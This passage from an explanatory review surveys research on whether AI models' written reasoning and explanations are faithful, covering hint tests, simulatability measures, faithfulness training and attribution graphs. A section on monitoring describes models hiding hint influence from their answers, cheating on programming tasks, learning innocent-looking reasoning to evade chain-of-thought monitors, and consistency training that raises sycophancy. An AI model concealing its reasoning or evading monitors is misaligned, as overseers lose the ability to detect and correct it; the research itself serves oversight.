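In March 2026, Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each received 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. When a hint changed their answer, models acknowledged its influence in 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% of cases (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

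Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint less often than others, and acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a harmful hint can conflict with the model's working, so the model has to comment on it, whereas a helpful hint needs no comment.

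These rates are mostly higher than Anthropic's, but that doesn't show that models have become more open, because the rates depend on what counts as a mention. Suppose a model works out an answer and then adds that the professor agrees. The hint appears in the text, but as a check on the answer rather than a reason for it. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints such as the professor's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young estimates that the choice of classifier could change the results by up to 30 points.

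That second paper compares the chain of thought with the answer the user sees. It searches both for keywords such as "professor" or "unauthorized" in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the chain of thought and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
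| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate in Young's first paper, used the keywords in its chain of thought but not in its answer in 92.5% of its cases. Someone who read only its answers would rarely have learned about the hints.

The percentages are rough. Some keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with a hint, and the search misses paraphrases. The definition of a case also includes mistakes that a model would have made without the hint. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, so a hint's absence from it does not establish the suppression that *Lie to Me* suggests. Young's second paper proposes that the gap is a side effect of training rather than intentional deception. The difference between hints gives some support to an effect of training. Models named the professor in both the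 chain of thought and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but mentioned unauthorised or leaked information only in the chain of thought in 62.7%.

### Can reasoning be faithful if it omits the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model's written reasoning can omit an influence on its answer without being unfaithful. A network's calculations involve many influences at once, so any short text about them has to leave some out. They therefore distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, which misrepresent the reasoning.

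They first repeated the hint test on three fairly small models, and it classified at least 80% of the relevant texts as unfaithful. They then gave those texts two other tests. The filler test classified more than 20% of the texts as faithful in many settings, and as many as 60% in one. The other test adjusts the model's weights to make it forget one reasoning step at a time, then checks whether this changes the answer the model gives without writing any reasoning. For one of the models, this test classified at least half of the texts it could assess as faithful, whatever the task or kind of hint.

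These figures show that the tests disagree, but not that the hint test is wrong. The forgetting test is lenient because it counts the whole text as faithful if even one step is influential. The filler test measures whether the text affected the answer, and a misleading argument for fish could strongly affect the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a smaller number would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the chance reached almost 90% with 16 texts. They take this as evidence that the model could describe the hint's influence but often left it out. This is weak evidence, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its texts would mention it at least once in 16 texts about 89% of the time, and a user normally reads only one. Extra texts made little difference for the three small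 models when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this difference supports their reading, but it could also arise if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

Their best evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect an answer. Suppose a model gives the answer "fish" a probability of 10% after writing its normal reasoning without a hint.

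- **Direct effect:** the researchers add the hint but keep the normal reasoning. If the probability of fish rises to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points.
- **Indirect effect:** they remove the hint but insert the reasoning the model wrote when it had the hint. If the probability is now 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points.

The second calculation leaves out the hint, so only the reasoning can have raised the probability. Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for the professor hint on all three tasks and all three small models, even though the written reasoning did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was larger for the black squares.

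This shows that such reasoning isn't always made up to fit an answer the model has already chosen. But readers still have the problem they had with Camburu and colleagues' explain-first design. The argument for fish may have led the model to answer "fish", but the reader doesn't know that a hint led the model to write that argument, and would want to know this when deciding whether to trust the answer.

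Zaman and Srivastava also had trouble detecting whether a text mentioned the hint. The language model they used as a judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the texts that did. They repeated the filler and forgetting tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

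### Mention, causation and usefulness

Much of this dispute comes from using "faithful" for three different properties: whether the written reasoning mentions a cause of the answer, whether it is itself a cause, and whether it helps a reader notice a problem.

| Property | How researchers test it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions a cause of the answer | Plant a hint and look for it in the text | Whether the text affected the answer |
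| The text is a cause of the answer | Delete or alter the text and see whether the answer changes | Why the model wrote that text |
| The text helps a reader notice a problem | Give the text to a reviewer and count the problems it catches | Whether the text describes how the model reached its answer |

A text can have any of these properties without the others. In the fish example, the model might mention the hint but still give the same answer when its reasoning is deleted. It might write, without mentioning the hint, a false argument that leads it to answer "fish". Or it might argue for obesity at length and then switch to fish without giving a reason. A reader could tell from the switch alone that something had gone wrong.

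### When the text affects the answer

Two papers from September 2026 examine the second property more closely. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7 or inserting a false claim stated confidently, then deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They counted the error as carried through if the model's final answer was wrong.

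For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, this depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Accuracy before any change | Altered steps that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The table doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of the type of error, because the researchers altered numbers and operations in the school mathematics but inserted misleading statements in the other two sets. They therefore tested the missing combinations. Misleading statements carried through in 6.5% of cases in school mathematics, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases in difficult arithmetic, so difficulty mattered much more than the type of error. A second small model showed the same pattern. In a third, which had learned from a reasoning model, errors carried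 through less often overall.

Jia and Mu have weaker evidence for their conclusion that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks. A model can recover from a bad step by ignoring it, or by noticing it and writing "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", in which case it has plainly used the text. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort these recoveries, and the share classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the instructions they gave it. The share of errors that carried through did not depend on those instructions, so the evidence for the effect of difficulty is stronger.

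The result supports Anthropic's suggestion that models may reveal more on tasks they cannot do without writing out their reasoning. It also means that researchers who test easy questions may underestimate how much the written reasoning matters on hard ones. Difficulty depends on the model, so a task that requires written reasoning from one model may not require it from its successor.

Even when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts do. Du and colleagues measured the importance of each step in solutions to mathematics problems. They had the model finish the solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences that look equally important had different effects. The model first wrote that it had perhaps made an error in the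 problem setup. This did not change the probability that it would reach its original answer. Later it wrote that the error was perhaps in the coordinates of point A, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

They then asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that random variation in the measurements would allow. A model trained for this task came close to that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but stayed far below it when the answer was right.

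A low score on this measure does not mean that a step was unnecessary. If the model would almost always write that step next, the probability of success calculated beforehand already takes it into account, so writing the step changes little even if the answer depends on it. For the same reason, Du and colleagues go too far in concluding that better models have effectively solved more of the problems before they start writing. With its reasoning mode switched on, one model was more likely than not to succeed from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses, up from 24%. But those probabilities were estimated from attempts that all still included written reasoning.

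### What an overseer can notice

Developers also want to use chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, such as a model cheating on a programming task. A chain of thought can be good enough for this even if it omits many influences on the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, recommends that developers invest in this monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it may be fragile.

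OpenAI's researchers measured monitorability by having one model review another's work. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, they multiply the share of bad cases the reviewer catches by the share of good cases it correctly clears. A reviewer that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI reports that reviewers who read the chain of thought did far better than those who saw only the model's actions and outputs, and that longer chains of thought made problems easier to detect. However, reading the reasoning has sometimes made an automated reviewer miss more problems.

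How long this advantage lasts depends partly on training. A model penalised whenever its reasoning looks bad could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving, so OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. When it discovered that it had accidentally graded them while training several models, it found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

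In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues looked at other parts of OpenAI's training process. They measured two abilities that could make models harder to monitor. The first was solving problems without writing any reasoning, which may leave little for an overseer to read. The second was controlling what the model writes in its chain of thought, since a model with more control could hide more. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought.

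Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

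Both measures are indirect, as the researchers acknowledge. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. A model's ability to hide something is also not evidence that it does so. More direct evidence of a decline comes from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

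Developers can offset some of this by using a smaller model that writes longer reasoning. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long reasoning could sometimes match a more powerful one with short reasoning, and was easier to monitor. But the smaller model needed more computing power to do it, which gives a company that handles millions of requests a financial reason to choose the model that is harder to monitor.

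## 2020 to 2026: judging an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour

Hint tests work only on models that follow the hints, and newer models do so less often. In 2025 Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Researchers can instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal had done this with students as the observers and explanations from methods such as LIME. Researchers have since applied the test to written explanations, usually with a second language model as the observer.

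The basic measure is simulatability gain, which is the observer's accuracy in predicting the system with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. In the lender example, an observer knows that the program approved the applicant with all three advantages and tries to predict its decisions for the other seven possible applicants. He assumes that lenders care most about credit records, so he expects the program to approve everyone with a clean record, and he is right about four of the seven. After reading the trace, "Income high: yes. Credit record clean: yes. Approve", he expects approval only for applicants with both a high income and a clean record. He is then right about six, and wrong only about the applicant with a high income, a guarantor and a bad record. The gain is 6/7 − 4/7, or about 29 percentage points.

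### When the explanation gives away the answer

The simplest version of the test asks the observer to predict a model's answer from its explanation of that answer. But if a model explains a rating with "this review is negative because the reviewer disliked the film", the observer can copy the rating from the explanation without learning anything about how the model reached it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this label leakage and propose a correction for it in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

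Their observer was a version of the language model T5, which they trained to predict another model's answers. It made three predictions for each example: one from the input and the explanation, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough to predict the answer, they counted it as leaking. They calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then took the plain average of the two. Suppose there are 100 examples:

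| Explanations | Examples | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 76 (95%) | 25 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |

The uncorrected gain is 18 points, because the observer gets 86 right instead of 68. The corrected gain is (25 − 10) / 2, or 7.5 points.

Hase and colleagues do not think leaking makes an explanation bad. By their observer's estimate, human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions in CoS-E and 97% on the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. But the correction is weak when leaking is this common, because half the score on e-SNLI would depend on the 3% of explanations that don't leak.

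They also found that models scored higher on this measure when they wrote an explanation to fit a given answer than when they explained before answering. The best method, which wrote an explanation for every possible answer and had a classifier choose between them, scored nearly as well as human-written explanations. An explanation written to support an answer should make that answer easier to guess, whatever produced the answer, so the higher scores don't show that explaining afterwards is more faithful.

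### Asking about a different question

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoided leakage by testing whether a reader could use an explanation to predict the model's answers to other inputs. They call this counterfactual simulatability, where "counterfactual" means any related input, not the smallest change that would reverse the answer. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

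Their procedure has three steps:

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions.
2. People judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each question, using their own general knowledge to fill gaps. The researchers discard questions for which it implies none.
3. The original model answers the remaining questions. The share of its answers that match what people inferred is the explanation's precision.

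A separate score, generality, is higher when the remaining questions are more varied. "Humans do not eat meat" would apply to more kinds of question than "Muslims do not eat pork".

In one case GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it led readers to expect a yes to the second question.

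Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions and on choosing which of two replies people would prefer. Precision was only about 80% on questions with two possible answers, and reasoning written before the answer was not substantially better than an explanation written afterwards. More plausible explanations were no more precise, so training models to write explanations that people approve of might not make the explanations more precise.

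The 80% is hard to interpret because nobody made predictions without the explanations. Guessing would give 50%, but a person who worked out the right answer might often match GPT-4's answer anyway. The content of the explanations mattered, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen. But that comparison doesn't show how much ordinary explanations help people predict a model's answers.

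*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison by having both human users and language models predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing its explanations.

### The positive case

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made the same comparison for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave soon. They then paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset, which gave 7,000 pairs. The questions in a pair generally differed in no more than two features. Using real records avoided the medically impossible patients that automatic editing can produce.

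The observers were five language models. None was the most capable available, and four were also among the 18 models being tested. Each observer saw the first question, the tested model's answer to it, and the second question. It then predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it.

An observer who is already accurate has less room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

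normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the observer of the lender's program, this is (2/7) / (3/7), or 67%. The first two rows below are the lowest and highest results among the 18 models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
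| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour. Larger models did better within the Qwen family and tended to do better within the Gemma family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

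The result also held under several changes to the test. Rewording the prompts for one model made no significant difference. Explanations still helped when the observers had not seen the first answer. Chains of thought helped too, but less than the explanations written for users, perhaps because they were over five times as long and the relevant parts were harder to find.

The researchers also checked whether the observers' remaining mistakes arose because the models answered inconsistently. For two models, they calculated the normalised gain that an observer would achieve by always predicting the model's most likely answer. The results were 77.8% and 91.0%, compared with 35.6% and 34.9% for the explanations, so inconsistency did not account for most of the shortfall.

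### What a critic can answer

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's behaviour, even if a different model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Across the five families, normalised gains were 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

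This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's test of whether a person's report is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The models' own explanations helped observers more than outsiders' explanations did, but the outsiders' explanations still produced 88–95% of the gain. Another model, without access to the first one's reasoning, could therefore have written most of what helped the observers.

Some of the gain also came from correcting a common error: the observers too often predicted that changing the question would change the model's answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time without explanations and 12–20% with them. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of explanations, but they did not test whether a general warning against predicting so many changes would have had some of the same effect. The two strongest observers, which made this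 error less often, gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

A more basic objection, which also applies to tests on people, is that an explanation can predict behaviour without describing its cause. Suppose the lender's observer reads the false story about employment history and knows that only people with high incomes have long histories. He will then expect everyone with a high income to be approved, which is right for six of the seven other applicants. The false story therefore has the same gain as the trace.

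The models' small advantage over outsiders does not fully answer this objection. A model that associates low pay with resignations may give low pay as the reason an employee will leave, and may also predict that other badly paid staff will leave. Its explanation would help observers predict its answers even if something else had determined its answer about this employee. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, but GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently she had joined, while Claude cited several factors, including her low salary and junior position. When the researchers changed her education and length of service, the models gave different answers. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's. This shows that the explanations carried information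 about each model, but not that either model had reported how it reached its answer.

Some results were also much worse than the averages. The normalised gain was 42.8% on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For one Gemma model, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning its explanations made observers less accurate. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

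In roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. This count includes cases the observers would have got wrong anyway, so Mayne and colleagues overstate the finding when they call these explanations "highly misleading". They acknowledge that the models had no clear incentive to hide their reasons, so the results may not apply to a model that has one.

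### Testing the tests

Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that existing tests of written explanations measure only self-consistency. A model whose explanations were false but consistent would pass. They add that these tests cannot show that any single explanation is unfaithful. Their argument also applies to simulatability gain, because that measure compares a model's explanation of one answer with its answer to another question.

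Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, as Mayne and colleagues describe it, compares the parts of the input that mattered for the answer with the parts that mattered for the explanation. This looks at more than whether the outputs agree, but it assumes that a faithful explanation will depend on the same parts of the input as the answer. A model could use the same words for both and still misdescribe how it used them. The result may also depend on the method used to score each word's importance, since attribution methods often disagree.

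Researchers can also judge a test by trying it on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava do this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) by editing models. They score a test by its diagnosticity, which is how often it gives a faithful explanation a higher score than an unfaithful one. A test that scored explanations at random would be right half the time.

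One of their examples is a model that answers "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, because she is a singer. An explanation that cites how many albums she has sold would be unfaithful. Editing the model allows a more demanding comparison. If researchers alter it to treat Rihanna as a pilot, it should still answer "no", but the faithful explanation is now "because she is a pilot", while "because she is a singer" is merely plausible. A test that only rewards sensible explanations would wrongly score the singer explanation higher.

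As with planting snow in the photographs of wolves, the researchers know which explanation is faithful only if their edit changed the reason for the answer. The model might still answer "no" because of another fact about Rihanna that they didn't edit. A test that works on one planted fact may also do worse on a long argument with many causes. Sun's thesis proposes a separate framework, FaithMATE, for checking how reliable the tests for chains of thought are.

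### Training models to give faithful explanations

Developers cannot train a model on examples of faithful explanations, because nobody has a set of such examples. Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on the model, since a word that changes one model's answer may not affect another's. Hase and colleagues had already tried rewarding explanations that helped an observer predict the model's answer while penalising those that leaked it, which improved the leakage-corrected score in some settings.

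Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate training examples for two versions of Tulu-2, an older language model. They hid each word of a text in turn and found which one, when hidden, most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They used this word to make explanations in three styles, which named the word, repeated the text with the word hidden, or replaced the word so that the answer should change. They then trained the models on 50,000 such examples.

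The researchers scored each explanation by editing the text as the explanation indicated and checking whether the model's answer changed. Training improved the score in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. When the larger model classified the sentiment of social media posts, the score rose from 14% to 26% for naming the word and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Training the models on correct answers to the tasks instead had little effect or made their explanations worse.

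Even the constructed examples that named or hid a word changed the answer only 30–34% of the time on the sentiment task. A low score doesn't mean that most explanations were false, because other words may support the same answer, as in ERASER's deletion tests.

Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of explanation the models had not practised. A model trained to name the important word also got better at hiding or replacing it. The improvement carried over less to new tasks, and did so reliably only when models named words. After training on sentiment, the larger model improved by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics.

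Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had merely learned a fixed list of words. The trained model often named words such as "not" and "hate" when classifying sentiment, and "Iraq" and "Google" when classifying news, so it had learned something more flexible than a fixed list. But another model could probably guess that "Google" matters when classifying news. To show that training had improved self-knowledge, they would need to compare the trained model's explanations with another model's, as Mayne and colleagues did.

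Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to make models' explanations more faithful. They inserted a random word into a question, or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. They measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, so a model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would score zero.

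The correlation for random words rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B, two fairly small models. Cheah and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to datasets they had not used in training. They also report correlations of 0.66 and 0.61 for hints, but these are less certain because the paper gives identical figures for a different training method.

The other method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. When the insertion was a random word, the correlation between their replies and the truth rose to 0.54 and 0.55. But when the same models explained their answers, they still usually failed to mention the influence, and often wrote that the word had made no difference.

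Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. Llama trained on random words had a correlation of 0.18 on hints, which is small but interesting given how different the two look. Training Llama on hints did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. Weak transfer is a serious limitation because a developer cannot train a model on every influence that might affect its answers.

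The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to falsely mention an influence, but they may leave out details a reader needs. The reward covers only the inserted word or hint, so the rest of the explanation could still be wrong.

Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge that they recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers but did not update these records as training altered the model. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from changes in the model's decisions rather than in its explanations.

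In their position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat such changes as a legitimate aim in some cases. They propose training models on groups of related answers instead of one answer at a time, and distinguish changing a model's descriptions to match its behaviour from changing its behaviour to match its descriptions. Either could make an explanation accurate. If the lender's program started using employment history, the false explanation that it did so would become true for future applicants but remain false for the applicant who had already received it.

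Training for consistency can also reward the wrong behaviour. Pres and colleagues warn that a model might avoid contradicting itself by giving cautious, unhelpful answers, so they recommend rewarding helpfulness too. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users regardless of the facts.

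## 2023 to 2026: checking explanations against the inside of the model

The trace of the lender's program and the false story about employment history let an observer predict the same number of decisions, so someone has to look at the program to find out which is faithful. Researchers can look inside a language model too, because anyone who has its weights can record its activations, the numbers its internal units pass on as it processes a text. But activations are no more readable than weights, so researchers first have to work out what the activations represent.

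### One model describes another's neurons

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons, or internal units, of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* outlines the three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text, along with the neuron's activations on them, and writes a short description, such as "color-related words".
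2. GPT-4 predicts from the description how strongly the neuron will activate on each word of a set of passages.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is the correlation between them, so a perfect description scores 1.

This is a simulatability test for a single neuron, with GPT-4 as the observer. In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than people's. The descriptions covered only when a neuron was active, not its effect. A neuron that activates on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

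In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of those that activated it fitted the description. Within this group, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher did not have fewer errors.

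The scores were misleading because each was based on only ten passages, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as activating on "2000" and "2001". If 1% of passages contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) that at least one of the five random passages does. The other 95% of the time, the mistake doesn't affect the score.

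Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their descriptions suggested. In their illustration, a researcher tests a neuron described as "years" by recording its activation on "The year after 2000 is" and inserting it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. Their experiments swapped the activations of groups of neurons on tasks such as converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, and much less than neurons chosen because they activated on the relevant words.

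This causal test checks for more than OpenAI had claimed about its descriptions. A network can spread one concept over hundreds of neurons, so a description of one neuron may be accurate even if changing that neuron does nothing. But the test with words and phrases checked exactly what the descriptions stated, and even the best-scoring ones often failed it. Many descriptions were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food.

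### How Claude added 36 and 59

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe in a phrase. Researchers at Anthropic therefore trained a separate network to represent a model's activations with features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to one concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

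They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer and activated a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and Claude answered 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it is a good justification for the answer. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths, neither of which carries a 1. Claude's account was partly right, since one path did use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5.

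Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the two paths it uses to add developed as training adjusted its weights. Nisbett and Wilson's theory about people similarly separates the process that makes a choice from the knowledge people use to explain it.

In another of their examples, Claude's explanation matched what the researchers found inside the model. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before it answered, although the question did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed those features,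 Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of a different condition it had also represented. This was a textbook case, so it doesn't show that Claude would explain harder diagnoses as accurately.

### How researchers build the graph

Lindsey and colleagues read these paths from an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

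1. Train a replacement for the parts of the model that contain its neurons. The replacement learns to reproduce those parts' outputs using features, with a penalty for having too many active at once. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Choose a prompt and run the original model on it. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original's activations, add an "error node" to make up the difference. Copy the attention weights, which control how information moves between words, from the original model.
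3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The arrow's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give a strength of 0.6.
4. Remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the answer. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
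5. Label the remaining features by reading texts on which they are active, and group similar ones together.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers can test it by changing features in that model. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph included features for Texas. The researchers replaced them with features for California, and Claude answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also helped Claude predict the year in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the graph.

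These tests are necessary because the replacement is still a surrogate, even though it imitates the original model's internal activations as well as its outputs. Before researchers added error nodes, the largest replacement for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original for only 50% of prompts. The outputs matched exactly afterwards only because the error nodes supplied whatever was missing.

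Copying the attention weights also leaves out how the model decided where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Using the graph, they traced the answer to a feature that was active just after option B, but the graph did not show how Claude had recognised 1945 as correct. They also disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

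The replacement can also get the steps wrong while reproducing the output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a toy model whose steps the researchers already knew. The replacement turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, which the penalty on active features encouraged. Similarly, the points table gave the same decisions as the lender's rule without using the rule's "and" and "or". The paper also reports preliminary evidence of the problem in real language models.

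So a graph that contradicts a model's explanation does not automatically refute it. In the addition case, the citation experiment supports the last-digit path more strongly than the graph could alone. The case also doesn't show how often Claude misdescribes its own methods. The graph method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Researchers from several other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

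### Asking for preferences that researchers planted

Researchers can avoid relying on a graph by training a known cause of decisions into the model, much as others have edited facts in a model to test measures of faithfulness. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give each attribute a particular weight when choosing between options. A model choosing between flats, for example, might learn to give natural light twice as much weight as ceiling height. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute.

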